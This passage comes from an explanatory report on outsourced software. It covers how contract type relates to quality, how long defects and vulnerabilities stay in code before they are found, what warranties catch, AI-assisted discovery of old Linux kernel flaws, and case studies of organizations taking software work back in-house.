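The bank used the capped forms with vendors it knew less well. Vendors with firm fixed-price contracts had done less than a tenth as much earlier business with the bank as those with standard fixed-price contracts. Vendors with capped time-and-materials contracts had done about half as much as those without a cap. Fink and colleagues interpret this as protection against vendors that might exploit the bank. Part of the pattern could come from counting only business signed after January 2000, because even a vendor with decades of work for the bank would appear new in the first months of the data.

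When Fink and colleagues merged the five contract types into two or three, the vendor's history with the bank became a weaker predictor of contract type and was generally not statistically significant. A study that compares only fixed-price with time-and-materials contracts may therefore group together contracts that buyers use with quite different vendors. Fink and colleagues explain how the bank chose its contracts, but their data do not include the quality of the finished software.

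### Contract type and delivered quality

Economic theory does not settle whether fixed-price or hourly contracts should produce better software. A fixed price rewards a vendor for doing less work, but a vendor that bills by the hour may assign weaker staff or prolong the project.

Gopal and Koka, in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, drew a random sample of 120 projects that a software company in Bangalore had completed over two years. They obtained data on 105 of them, 61 at a fixed price and 44 on time and materials. Quality, scored as the average of five questionnaire items, was about a quarter of a point higher in the fixed-price projects. This difference remained after they adjusted for project size and length, unstable requirements, staff turnover and other factors.

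Managers at the vendor rated the quality. Gopal and Koka chose them partly because software is a credence good, so clients would have had trouble rating it. For 46 projects, they could compare the ratings with the number of defects reported during acceptance testing and the number of requests for modifications. Projects with more of either received lower ratings, which is some evidence that the ratings reflected actual quality.

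However, defects, modification requests, contract type, effort and duration together explained only 30% of the variation in managers' ratings. Managers rated fixed-price projects about 0.38 points higher than other projects with the same number of defects and requests and the same effort and duration. They may have known about good work that the counts missed, or judged those projects more kindly.

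A related study, *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), also found higher quality under fixed prices, in 100 projects by a leading Indian vendor. Its explanation is that vendors have more to lose on fixed-price projects, so they assign better-trained people to them. Higher quality went with higher profit margins only under fixed prices. The two studies' samples may well overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

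Staffing and profit motives explain low defect counts better than they explain good code structure. Under a fixed price, the vendor gets no extra pay for fixing bugs that the client finds in testing, so careful programmers pay for themselves. The eleven copies, by contrast, cost the insurer's supplier nothing before acceptance. A fixed price could therefore reduce visible defects while worsening internal quality. Manager ratings and acceptance-test defects are poor measures of internal quality.

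In the 93 projects of *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, the vendor and its clients' choice of contract also depended on the uncertainty of the requirements, the size of the team and shortages of resources, among other things. According to an erratum by Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 55 of these contracts were fixed-price and 38 were time-and-materials. If fixed-price contracts are used mainly for jobs that both sides understand well, those jobs might have turned out better under any contract.

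Gopal and Koka tried to correct for this with Heckman's two-stage method. They first estimated how likely each project was to have a fixed price, given its known characteristics. They then used that estimate to calculate an extra term for the quality equation, meant to account for unmeasured differences that affect both the contract and the quality. The direction of the results did not change. Risks such as unstable requirements and staff turnover were also about equally common under both kinds of contract in their sample. This makes it less likely that easier jobs explain the whole difference, but the correction depends on how well they modeled contract choice, and all 105 projects came from one vendor.

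Gopal and Koka asked managers how far the vendor and client on a project had adapted to each other over payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management. More of this flexibility was associated with better quality on time-and-materials projects. On fixed-price projects, it made almost no difference to quality but was associated with higher profits for the vendor. Flexibility can include extending the warranty beyond the contract, which gives slow-to-appear faults more time to surface while the vendor still pays to fix them. The same manager reported both the flexibility and the quality of a project, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with independent raters.

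The managers also rated work more highly when the client had a more experienced IT department. Such departments may notice poor work sooner, but they may also write better specifications, and this study cannot separate the two effects.

### Faults missing from the records

Differences in logging can make equally good systems appear to differ in quality. Suppose two systems contain 40 faults each, of which users would encounter 60% within one year and 90% within three. The first system's vendor works at a fixed price and leaves when its one-year warranty ends, so the log contains 24 faults. The second system's vendor bills by the hour and stays for three years, so the log contains 36. The second system therefore appears to have 50% more faults.

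Clients and vendors also have different reasons to log a problem. A client with a warranty wants every fault recorded, while a vendor that must fix faults for free might prefer to classify a fault as a new request. Under a time-and-materials contract, the vendor gets paid either way and has less reason to dispute the classification. Counts of defects and modification requests may therefore differ between contracts even when the code is the same.

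None of these studies tries to establish when the buyer discovered that delegated work was bad. The ten-year failure data come closest, because a failure has a date. But the competing-risks model does not distinguish between a client who understood the cause of a failure the same afternoon and one who understood it a year later. The study of 1,824 projects measures the repair of debt, which happens at the end of the response lag. The vendor managers in Bangalore rated completed projects without recording whether or when a client became dissatisfied.

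### What buyers report

In *Opportunism still remained alive*, Gurcaylilar-Yenidogan and Erdogan surveyed 138 software buyers in Turkey about whether their suppliers acted opportunistically, pursuing their own interests at the buyer's expense. A supplier might, for example, hide how little effort it has made or refuse to provide an update so it can sell a new installation.

The study tested whether buyers that are unsure what they need come to depend on their suppliers, and whether this dependence makes them easier to exploit. Uncertainty was linked to dependence when buyers had strong trust in the supplier's competence. Once buyers were dependent, more detailed and rigid contracts were associated with more opportunism by suppliers.

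A rigid contract might provoke a supplier into doing only what the text requires, or charging for anything extra. But a buyer that already distrusts its supplier, or has had a bad experience with it, is also likely to insist on a more detailed contract. A detailed contract also gives the buyer more clauses to check the supplier's conduct against, so the buyer may notice more breaches even if no more occur. A survey cannot easily distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that a vaguer contract would protect buyers better.

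Gurcaylilar-Yenidogan and Erdogan describe their subject as opportunism that suppliers have carried out rather than merely intended, but the answers measure what buyers believe happened. Some buyers will have mistaken an honest delay for exploitation, and others will have missed real exploitation because the work looked fine. The insurer's managers would still have reported an honest supplier in the spring of 2022. Unclear requirements make both mistakes more likely. They also help the supplier in a dispute, because a buyer can enforce little once the failure is blamed on its own incomplete instructions.

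## How long defects stay in code before they are found

Researchers can often work backward from a repair through the code's history to find out when a programmer made the mistake, which contract files seldom show.

### Tracing a repair to its origin

Most researchers trace a bug's origin with a method called SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it. Researchers find the lines that a programmer changed or deleted to fix the bug, and treat the previous edit to those lines as its origin. If a programmer corrects a wrong deductible on line 40 in May 2022, and a colleague had last edited that line in March 2020, they count the bug's lifetime as 26 months.

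This can go wrong in several ways. The colleague may only have renamed something in March 2020 and left an older mistake in place. A repair may only add new lines, such as a missing check, so there is no old line to look up. Some bugs do not come from a change to the program. Programmers of the search engine ElasticSearch wrote correct code to download plug-ins from the code-hosting site GitHub, but it failed about seven months later because GitHub had changed its interface.

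In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues traced 116 bugs by hand to measure how often SZZ is wrong. The bugs came from ElasticSearch and from Nova, a part of the cloud software OpenStack. For each bug, they imagined a perfect test and worked back through the history to the first version that would have failed it. They identified the change that introduced the bug in 72 cases and could not reach a conclusion in 27. No change to the code had introduced the other 17, which made up 21% of the bugs in Nova and 9% of those in ElasticSearch.

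They then ran four versions of SZZ on these bugs. An improved version flagged 79 changes in Nova, only 28 of them correctly, and missed 7 that had introduced bugs. No version included the right change among its candidates for more than 63% of the bugs. A buyer that used SZZ to assign blame would sometimes blame a supplier for someone else's mistake. Averages over many bugs are safer, as long as SZZ's dates are too early about as often as too late.

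### Four years for an average security flaw

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) needed only the average time that vulnerabilities stayed in code for *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) from 11 large open-source projects. When a repair could be traced to several earlier changes, they averaged the dates of those changes, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the repaired code.

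They checked this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced. It overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Errors for individual vulnerabilities were much larger, with a standard deviation of over 900 days, so an estimate for a single vulnerability is very unreliable. The average of a hundred estimates should be within about 176 days of the true average.

| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
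|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel (core of an operating system) | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network monitoring) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

These lifetimes run from the first change that contributed to the flaw until the last repair, so they add up all three lags.

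The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, except for the few above about 5,000 days. In an exponential distribution, a flaw that has gone unnoticed for nine years is as likely to be found in its tenth year as a new flaw is in its first. If the average lifetime is four years, a flaw that has gone unnoticed for three years will take another four years to find, on average. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a long quiet period about how soon the remaining flaws will be found.

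The table is not a ranking of quality. New code cannot contain old flaws, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes closely track the age of a project's code. A project can also have many flaws that are found quickly. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that vulnerabilities had shorter lifetimes in Firefox than in the operating system OpenBSD, although Firefox had nearly ten times as many for its size. They suggest that Firefox's larger community of developers and its public test versions may explain the faster discovery.

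### Why another study found 511 days

*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 open-source projects. Half lasted no more than 511 days, or about seventeen months, and the average was 948 days. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a median of 1,078 days and an average of 1,501 days, or about four years. Part of the gap between seventeen months and four years therefore comes from comparing a median with an average.

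Most of the remaining gap could come from when the two teams started counting. About 61% of Iannone and colleagues' vulnerabilities took more than one change to create, and they counted from the last of these, when the flaw was complete. Alexopoulos and colleagues defined a lifetime as starting with the first. In the vulnerabilities with several contributing changes, the first and last were 1,520 days apart on average. Counting from the first would raise Iannone and colleagues' average from 948 days to roughly 1,870, which is more than Alexopoulos and colleagues' figure. That estimate is probably too high, since only 68% of the contributing changes Iannone and colleagues checked by hand were correctly identified, and a misidentified change can make the first and last seem further apart.

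The starting point for measuring a defect's age could matter in a warranty dispute. Suppose a supplier leaves out a security check in 2020 on a screen that only employees can open, and the buyer's staff put that screen on the public internet in 2022. The flaw dates from 2020 and is the supplier's if the count starts when the check was left out, but it dates from 2022 if the count starts when the screen became public.

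The studies also sampled different kinds of projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues required at least 100 cataloged vulnerabilities per project, which favors large, long-lived programs, and included only projects written mainly in C or C++. Iannone and colleagues studied projects in many languages, with an average of three or four vulnerabilities each. Programmers removed flaws in how programs check user input, which are common in web applications, sooner than other flaws.

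### Bugs that outlast a release

Ordinary bugs can also stay hidden for a long time. In *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, Chen, Nagappan and colleagues call a bug dormant if nobody reports it until after the next version has come out. They studied 20 open-source systems from the Apache Software Foundation. In the median version, 33% of the bugs introduced were dormant. Of the bugs reported against the median version, 18.9% had been introduced in an earlier one.

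A version can last a few weeks or a year, so these percentages do not convert into months. Chen and colleagues dated each bug from the earliest version its report listed as affected, so a bug looks newer than it is when someone lists only the version on their own computer.

Once a dormant bug was reported, programmers fixed it in a median of 5 days, compared with 8 for other bugs, so nearly all of the delay was in noticing dormant bugs. The fixes were larger, at 19 lines compared with 10, and more experienced programmers made them.

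Dormant bugs make new software look better than it is. In the median version, 29.4% of the files with no known bugs contained one that somebody reported later. In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) measured how these bugs affect programs that learn from past bugs where testers should look next. They trained 15 such programs on data from 19 Apache projects, once with only the bugs known at the time and once with those found later included. In the BookKeeper project, 836 entries in the training data, each one unit of code in one release, were defective, but only 167 were labeled defective at the time. In the Chukwa project, 1,010 of the 1,031 defective entries were labeled defective at the time.

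Training on the incomplete labels reduced recall, the share of defective code that a program flags, by a median of about 90%. Precision, the share of a program's warnings that are right, barely changed for most programs. A manager who saw only the warnings would therefore have had little reason to suspect a problem.

As a simple remedy, Falessi and colleagues also tried leaving out the code labeled clean in the latest release. This raised recall by 41% and precision by 17% on average. Doing so for the last two releases raised recall by 67% with almost no loss of precision, but doing so for the last four reduced precision by 39%. A buyer that scores its suppliers by reported bugs could similarly wait a release or two before crediting them for a clean record.

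### Why bugs escape testing

Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, compared 7,128 bugs that surfaced after release with as many that developers had caught before release in the same projects. The clearest difference was the age of the code; its size and complexity differed little between the groups. If one picks a bug from each group at random, the one found after release is in the older code about four times out of five in the C and C++ projects, and about seven times out of ten in the Java projects.

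Their explanation is that old code comes to depend on unwritten assumptions, so a programmer can break one with a change that passes every test. But users have also had more time to run old code, so they may have had more chances to find its bugs before the developers did.

Cotroneo and colleagues found that projects took a median of 25 days to close reports of escaped bugs in C and C++ and 28 days in Java, compared with 14 days in both groups for bugs that developers had caught earlier. This does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that programmers repaired dormant bugs faster, because that study compared dormant bugs with other bugs reported against released versions.

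The result suggests that a buyer may catch mistakes more easily in the acceptance test of a new system than when testing later changes. The insurer later changed its deductibles in code that was already a year or two old, where a mistake is more likely to get past the tests.

### How long poor structure lasts

The insurer's eleven copies would not appear in any of these figures, because nobody would have filed a bug report about a system that paid every claim correctly. Programmers use the term "code smell" for a visible sign of poor structure, such as a single unit of code that does far too many jobs. Tufano, Palomba and colleagues (2017), in *When and Why Your Code Starts to Smell Bad*, followed code smells through the histories of 200 open-source projects. About 80% of the smells were never removed. Of the rest, only 9% disappeared because a programmer had deliberately restructured the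 code, which is less than 2% of all the smells.

An average lifetime for code smells would therefore cover only the minority that disappeared. Some of the remaining smells are in code that nobody edits and may do no harm. But a buyer who expects programmers to find and clean up poor structure in the course of their work will usually be disappointed.

### What a warranty would catch

Lifetimes give a rough value for *F*(*T*), the probability of discovery by date *T*, which helps determine whether a vendor gains by cutting quality. If discovery times are exponential with an average of *m* years, then

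*F*(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*).

If faults take an average of four years to be found, about 6% of them (1 − e^(−0.25/4)) will be found within a 90-day warranty. The table repeats the calculation for an average of two years, which is close to Chromium's, and seven years, which is close to OpenSSL's.

| Length of warranty | Average of 2 years | Average of 4 years | Average of 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
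| 90 days | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 year | 39% | 22% | 13% |
| 2 years | 63% | 39% | 25% |
| 4 years | 86% | 63% | 44% |

Alexopoulos and colleagues' data agree well with the middle column. Developers had repaired 20% of the vulnerabilities after 376 days, half after 1,081 days, and 90% after 3,520 days, or almost ten years. If a one-year warranty gives a 22% chance of discovery, it deters a vendor that cares only about money only if the penalty is at least four and a half times what the vendor saves by cheating. With a 90-day warranty, the penalty would have to be about seventeen times the saving.

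The calculation leaves out faults that nobody ever finds. If they make up a third of all faults, a one-year warranty catches 15% instead of 22%. No one can determine from code history what share of faults is never found.

It also assumes that all faults are equally hard to find. Suppose half of them take one year on average to find and the other half take seven. The overall average is still four years, but a one-year warranty now catches 38%. The Linux kernel's records suggest that ordinary bugs vary like this. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counted how often a repair to the kernel later needed a repair of its own. Of the further repairs made within two years, about 68% came in the first six months, whereas the exponential formula with a four-year average would put only 29% there. A short warranty therefore probably works better against ordinary bugs than the table suggests. An acceptance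 test reduces this advantage because it removes the easy faults before the warranty begins.

These lifetimes are measured up to the repair, while a warranty requires only that the buyer report the fault in time. The difference is small if the repair soon follows discovery. In *SoK* (2026), a study of how kernel bugs get from discovery to repair, the median wait in the stages that need people was 35 days across 6,946 bugs.

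Repairs can also be faulty. Before 2026, every hundred repairs to the kernel led to about eight further repairs within two years. According to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), developers noticed most incomplete repairs of kernel security bugs after 50 to 200 days, but in one case they overlooked a spelling error for 1,564 days. If the warranty on a repair ends with the original one-year warranty, a repair made in the eleventh month has almost no cover.

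The largest uncertainty is whether open-source lifetimes apply to private code. Anyone can inspect open-source programs, and security researchers do so for money or reputation. Only the supplier and perhaps a few of the buyer's staff read the code of a private claims system, so its security flaws may well last longer. But an insurer's clerks use the system all day and would notice a wrong payout sooner than a volunteer would. More attention does not always help much. Iannone and colleagues found almost no correlation between a project's popularity on GitHub and how long its vulnerabilities lasted, though popularity is a crude measure of how many people read the code.

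### Old faults that AI tools are finding

In 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's programming agent Claude Code to find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2003. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), he had identified five kernel vulnerabilities in all, and a person still had to check hundreds more potential crashes. Whittaker's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* describes another flaw found with the help of AI.

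Beale, who had Claude models do the analysis and most of the writing, compared the number of repairs to kernel code more than six months old with the number normal for code of that age. From 2018 to 2025, the ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.15 each year. In the first three quarters of 2026, it was 1.5, 2.5 and 3.9. Part of the rise comes from better record-keeping, and Beale puts the corrected figure for the third quarter at about 3. The increase was largest for the oldest code. Code written in 2016 has not become worse since then, so people are finding more of the faults that were already there.

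Beale says there is "strong circumstantial evidence, not proof" that AI is the cause. Contributors declared that they had used AI in about 30% of the repairs to older code in the third quarter, and the kernel's maintainers believe that actual use is far more widespread. Repairs by first-time contributors to the kernel rose from 258 in the last quarter of 2025 to 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026.

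Published lifetimes are nevertheless getting longer. The median age of the security bugs that kernel developers repaired rose from a little over three years in 2022–2025 to 4.9 years in 2026. Clearing out old bugs raises the average age of the bugs repaired, even though discovery has become faster. Lifetimes were already rising before these tools came into use, by about 43 days a year in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, as the code aged.

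The investment firm Pebblebed published kernel figures that seem to show the opposite. In its analysis of about 125,000 repaired bugs, the share found within a year rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Both figures are unreliable. The analysis depends on tags that link a repair to the change that introduced the bug, and even in 2015 only 4% of kernel changes carried one, so it would miss most quick repairs of 2010 bugs. The 2022 figure leaves out bugs that nobody has repaired yet.

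Open-source developers widely adopted fuzzers around 2016. These tools feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. In the kernel, Alexopoulos and colleagues found neither the surge of old vulnerabilities nor the later decline in lifetimes that they had expected to follow. Better tools should eventually shorten lifetimes, once people have used them to clear out the old faults and routinely check new code, but developers kept improving the fuzzers and kept finding very old flaws.

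There is no sign yet that people find faults in new code sooner. Repairs made in the summer of 2026 needed about half as many follow-up repairs within 30 days as those made in 2025. The 2026 repairs may be better, or developers may be too busy with old code to check them. In the second case, the missing follow-up repairs should appear over the next year or two.

If the threefold rate lasted and applied to other software, a 90-day warranty would still catch only 6% of faults, because the rise affects only code more than six months old. A one-year warranty would catch 39% instead of 22%. But the kernel's code is public, so anyone with an AI tool can search it. Private software would get the same benefit only if the buyer or the supplier ran such a search.

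## Why and when organizations take outsourced software back in-house

A company that cancels a large outsourcing contract and takes the work back in-house (backsourcing) often announces it, and researchers can ask its managers why they did so. These sources give clearer evidence of when the buyer gave up on the supplier than code histories, which show when programmers repaired a fault.

### The reasons buyers give

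Molléri and colleagues searched the research on information technology and found 17 papers with 26 cases of backsourcing, including two in which the company considered it but chose another vendor instead. Only six cases were clearly about software development. The others involved services such as data centers and application hosting, or the papers did not specify the work. The review counts the reasons given in the cases and in several surveys and interview studies:

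| Reason for backsourcing | All cases and studies | Software development cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 12 | 3 |
| High costs | 11 | 0 |
| Lack of control | 8 | 2 |
| Poor relationship with the vendor | 8 | 4 |
| Vendor's lack of competence | 8 | 2 |
| Change of strategy or management | 6 | 0 |

Quality was the most common reason overall, but among the software cases the most common was poor relations with the vendor. The margin was only four cases to three, and all four come from the same study of Scandinavian companies. Three of those four companies also complained about quality, and arguments about poor work can easily sour a relationship. At one company, the vendor's maintenance team got credit for the number of bugs it solved, and a manager said that it took the easy ones and left the critical ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers had the same incentive to concentrate on whatever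 the employer counted.

Organizations sometimes give an official reason for backsourcing that differs from the real one. A telecom company in the review said it had backsourced to save money, but interviews with its managers revealed gaps in the vendor's competence. At another company, the researchers suspected that cost was a pretext and that the chief executive thought the outsourcing agreement was bad. Counts based on stated reasons may therefore miss some cases of poor work and include others where the work was fine.

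The review also covers Whitten and Leidner's survey of 160 organizations, of which 70 kept their outsourcing agreement, 54 backsourced and 36 switched vendors. Poor product and service quality was the decisive reason for backsourcing rather than switching. Perhaps buyers who had received bad work doubted that another vendor would do better, or wanted to watch the work more closely.

In Whitten and Leidner's survey, 60% of the organizations that left their vendor brought the work back in-house and 40% went to another vendor. A study of backsourcing alone would miss those that switched. The share that switched may be higher elsewhere, since two older studies cited in Wong's *Understanding IT Backsourcing Decision* (2008) put the rate of backsourcing after a canceled contract at 22% and 34%. Some of the 70 organizations that stayed with their vendor may also have been unhappy.

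### The Norwegian welfare agency

The most detailed case is NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, which manages about a third of the state budget. For *Bringing it home* (2025), Lassenius, Mohagheghi and Seide Molléri interviewed 61 people at NAV and its vendors and analyzed the agency's internal records.

NAV was formed by a merger in 2006 and inherited about 300 systems and 600 contracts. Several large systems badly needed modernizing, and the old welfare organization had suffered an IT failure serious enough to prompt parliamentary hearings. NAV's IT director decided to outsource most development and maintenance, a decision nobody considered strategic at the time. He assumed that the best knowledge was on the open market and that NAV should not, or could not, compete for it.

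Development contracts ran for four years, and NAV could extend them twice, by a year each time. Most new versions came out in large quarterly releases, on weekends, because installing them meant shutting the systems down. NAV paid a fixed price for maintenance, including bug fixes, and paid separately for changes, so the two sides spent a lot of time arguing about whether something was a bug fix or a change. One manager recalled that when NAV reported an error, the vendor would answer that NAV had approved the specification and would have to pay for a change. The manager also said that NAV's staff, who were not developers, could not understand the vendors' technical proposals and had to trust them.

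The contracts also discouraged vendors from tidying the code. If a vendor's programmer introduced a fault while improving something, the vendor had to pay for the repair, but it earned nothing for a successful improvement. Project budgets often included no money for reducing technical debt, and NAV did not measure the debt. Fourteen interviewees mentioned the need to improve internal quality as a reason for taking the work back, while hardly anyone complained about the quality that users could see. Like the insurer, NAV had systems that worked but were hard to change.

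But cost was the main reason for the reversal. In a 2014 report, the consulting firm McKinsey criticized NAV's high development costs and software management. A new IT director then drew up a plan to take most systems back. He estimated that replacing a consultant with an employee would save about a million kroner, or $100,000, a year. Top management approved the plan in January 2017. NAV took back more than 100 systems in about three years, finishing by the end of 2019 except in one area, where the contract ran until early 2021. It had 90 developers of its own in 2017 and 309 in 2021.

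NAV spent about the same on IT staff and consultants in 2021 as in 2014, but the money paid for about 1,750 person-years of work instead of 1,400. NAV did not measure productivity before or after the change, so nobody knows how much more software it got.

### What NAV's numbers can show

In most areas, NAV's developers can now release changes themselves, several times a day if necessary. Releases became much more frequent from 2019. Incidents, which are problems reported to NAV's user support, clearly fell between June 2017 and May 2022.

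Neither trend isolates the effect of backsourcing, because NAV adopted agile methods at the same time. Agile teams build software in small steps, release it often and stay in close contact with the people who need it. NAV also introduced a new platform for releases and put its experts on pensions and other benefits into the same teams as the programmers. A vendor could have worked in much the same way under a different contract. The release figures are also hard to interpret, because a team can split the same work into ten small releases instead of one large one without producing more.

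The incident figures do not cover the period before NAV began taking systems back. They start several months after that, in June 2017, because NAV had changed its reporting system and could no longer supply the older data. Software also tends to become more reliable as people find and fix its faults, whoever employs them. NAV took over its systems area by area, so one could check whether incidents fell in each area only after its handover. Lassenius and colleagues show the decline by area but do not make this comparison. It would help rule out ordinary maturing as the cause, but it would not separate the effect of the new employer from that of the new methods, since each area got both at about the same time.

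Twenty-five interviewees thought quality had improved, twelve saw no change and eight worried that it had declined. Some said that teams now tested less before a release, so more faults reached users, but that the teams fixed them much faster. One vendor's representative estimated that even the smallest change used to take more than twenty hours of work, and that one person could now make it in an hour or two. A fault fixed within a day may do less harm than one that remains until the next quarterly release, but fixing it that quickly depends on users noticing it.

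Most of the interviewees had taken part in the change, and one of the three researchers worked for NAV, although she had not been involved in the backsourcing. Both facts may make the account too favorable.

NAV's dates show how slowly a large organization can respond. At least two years passed between McKinsey's report and the approval of the plan, and nearly three more before most of the systems were back in-house. NAV did not end any contract early. It hired and trained its own teams while the vendors were still working, and in three areas it used the contracts' optional extra years because it was not ready. The handover dates therefore depended mainly on when contracts ended and how fast NAV could hire.

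### How long contracts lasted

Other cases have less detail but more dates. McLaughlin and Peppard (2006), in *IT backsourcing*, and Wong both collected cases from press reports, and some cases appear in both papers. A more recent case comes from von Bary, Westner and Strahringer (2018), in *Adding experts' perceptions to complement existing research on information systems backsourcing*. The table shows the time from the signing or start of the contract to its termination or the decision to take the work back.

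| Customer and vendor | Contract length | Time to exit | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and Affiliated Computer Services | 7 years | 8 months | Restructuring and staff cuts |
| Sears and Computer Sciences Corp. (CSC) | 10 years | 11 months | Sears: vendor did not perform; CSC: Sears's merger with Kmart |
| Lehman Brothers and Wipro | Several years | 1 year | Poor service |
| Oxford Health Plans and CSC | 5 years | 18 months | Wish to regain control |
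| JPMorgan Chase and IBM | 7 years | 21 months | Merger with Bank One, new management, loss of control, vendor's lack of know-how |
| McDermott and AT&T | 10 years | 2 years | New management, poor service |
| Halifax Bank of Scotland and IBM | 10 years | 26 months | Merger |
| Cable & Wireless and IBM | 10 years | 2.5 or 4.7 years | Alleged overcharging |
| West Berkshire Council and Amey | 10 years | 3 years | Vendor could not make the expected savings |
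| Sainsbury's and Accenture | 7 years, extended by 3 | 3 or 5 years | Failed modernization of the supply chain |
| Bedfordshire Council and Hyder Business Services | 12 years | About 4 years | Council: vendor defaulted; vendor: no breach |
| Washington Mutual and IBM | 10 years | 5 years | New management, poor service |
| Prudential and Capgemini | 5 years | 5 years | Cost, new role for IT |
| Farmers Group and IBM | 10 years | 8 years | New management, acquisition, cost, vendor's lack of know-how |
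| thyssenkrupp and T-Systems | Not reported | Start date not reported | Problems working together |

Two of the entries are uncertain because the published dates conflict. McLaughlin and Peppard say the Sainsbury's contract started in November 2002, which would mean an exit after three years. But a seven-year contract extended by three years to 2010 must have started around 2000, which would mean an exit after five. McLaughlin and Peppard also date the Cable & Wireless contract to both 1998 and December 2000.

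The median time to exit in Wong's thirteen press cases was three years, although the median contract of known length was meant to last seven. Three years is probably shorter than is typical for backsourcing, because the press covers a canceled billion-dollar contract but seldom one that a company quietly allows to expire. McLaughlin and Peppard acknowledge this bias in their own cases.

Service quality was among the reasons for leaving in only four of Wong's thirteen cases, and those four companies left after one, two, three and five years. New management was a reason in six cases. Three of the four companies that complained about service also had new managers, so only Lehman Brothers left because of poor service alone. It left after one year, but that may not be a good guide to software, because most of the contracts in the table were largely for running computers, networks and help desks.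 Customers notice failures in those services within hours or days, but take much longer to notice poor internal quality in software.

### Why unhappy buyers stay

Leaving a vendor can be expensive. Farmers Group paid $4 million in fees and penalties, and Bedfordshire paid £7.7 million. Wong cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that backsourcing costs 2% to 15% of a contract's annual cost. *East, West, Would Home Really Be Best?*, a paper on companies that outsource work abroad, cites a range of $14 million to $107 million for JPMorgan Chase. Those amounts are almost exactly 2% and 15% of one year's share of the $5 billion contract, so they were probably calculated from Gartner's estimate rather than from JPMorgan's actual costs.

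Service can also get worse for a while when work returns in-house. At JPMorgan, staff who had moved to IBM and back were reluctant to commit to projects, and service suffered for up to a year. A buyer may therefore recognize poor work and still sensibly decide to tolerate it.

*East, West, Would Home Really Be Best?* tests this idea with a survey of companies in the United States and Britain. Dissatisfied companies were more inclined to backsource, but dissatisfaction had less effect where managers expected leaving to cost a lot of money or to reduce product quality. It had more effect where the move had political support inside the company. Expected technical difficulty made no clear difference. Dissatisfaction also had less effect in companies with money to spare, perhaps because they could afford to keep a bad arrangement. The survey measured inclination rather than action, so it cannot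 show how many months any of these factors adds to the response lag.

Companies that outsource lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Von Bary and colleagues interviewed sourcing experts, most of them consultants, who named missing staff, missing knowledge, switching costs and uncooperative vendors among the main obstacles. A telecom company in the review by Molléri and colleagues had taught its vendor how to make the company's products. The vendor then became a competitor, and the company had to pay what one participant called "a huge amount" to take part of a product back. A government agency tried to bring its software development in-house, but failed to absorb the knowledge in time and returned to its original outsourcing agreement.

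NAV had an easier time because its vendors cooperated. NAV paid them to train its staff, and many of their consultants stayed on in NAV's own teams. Where a lot of training was needed, it took two to six months, although some interviewees thought people needed up to two years to become fully productive.

Losing in-house skills lengthens both the recognition lag and the response lag. A company without programmers cannot read the code it has bought, so it may keep blaming its own instructions for late changes, as the insurer did. Once it understands the problem, it has nobody to take over the work.

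### Whether an exit date shows when the buyer found out

The date an organization takes software back in-house is usually weak evidence of when it recognized poor work. The contract, the cost of leaving and the search for staff all delay the move, and a merger can prompt it even when nothing is wrong with the work.

For Sainsbury's, other dates help separate when managers recognized the problem from when they responded. The company extended its contract with Accenture in 2003, so its managers presumably did not yet consider the work bad enough to leave. In 2004 it wrote off £260 million of IT and supply chain systems, some of which had not worked as planned, and in October 2005 it ended the contract. Managers therefore probably recognized the problem between the extension and the write-off, then took at least ten more months to leave. The full time from the start of the contract to the exit,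 three or five years, does not show how long Sainsbury's was unaware of the problem.

Cable & Wireless and IBM brought in a consultant in February 2002 to review how their contract compared prices with the market. Cable & Wireless sued over alleged overcharging in June 2003 and left the contract the same month. The sixteen months between the consultant's hiring and the lawsuit probably include some of both the recognition lag and the response lag. A dispute about prices is easier to settle with documents than one about the structure of code.

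One of the companies Wong interviewed, which she calls Alpha, had an unexpected outage about once a quarter and many complaints about its vendor's service. Alpha knew about these problems long before it left, but its contract did not let it leave early. It then extended the contract by a year to keep its services running and to add terms that let it take back one function at a time. Its head of IT, whom the new finance chief had hired because he believed in doing the work in-house, said that he would probably have backsourced anyway and that "cost was the excuse we use," so Alpha might have left even without the service problems.

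Exits that followed mergers are even weaker evidence of when clients noticed poor work. When JPMorgan Chase left IBM after 21 months, it said that its merger with Bank One had given it the scale and capabilities to run its own technology. The merged bank's new head of IT came from Bank One, where he had already taken work back from IBM and AT&T in 2002. Wong also lists loss of control and the vendor's lack of know-how among the reasons cited in the press, so JPMorgan may have been unhappy with the work as well, but the exit date does not show when it noticed any problems. Sears and its vendor disagreed about whether the vendor's performance or a merger had caused the exit.

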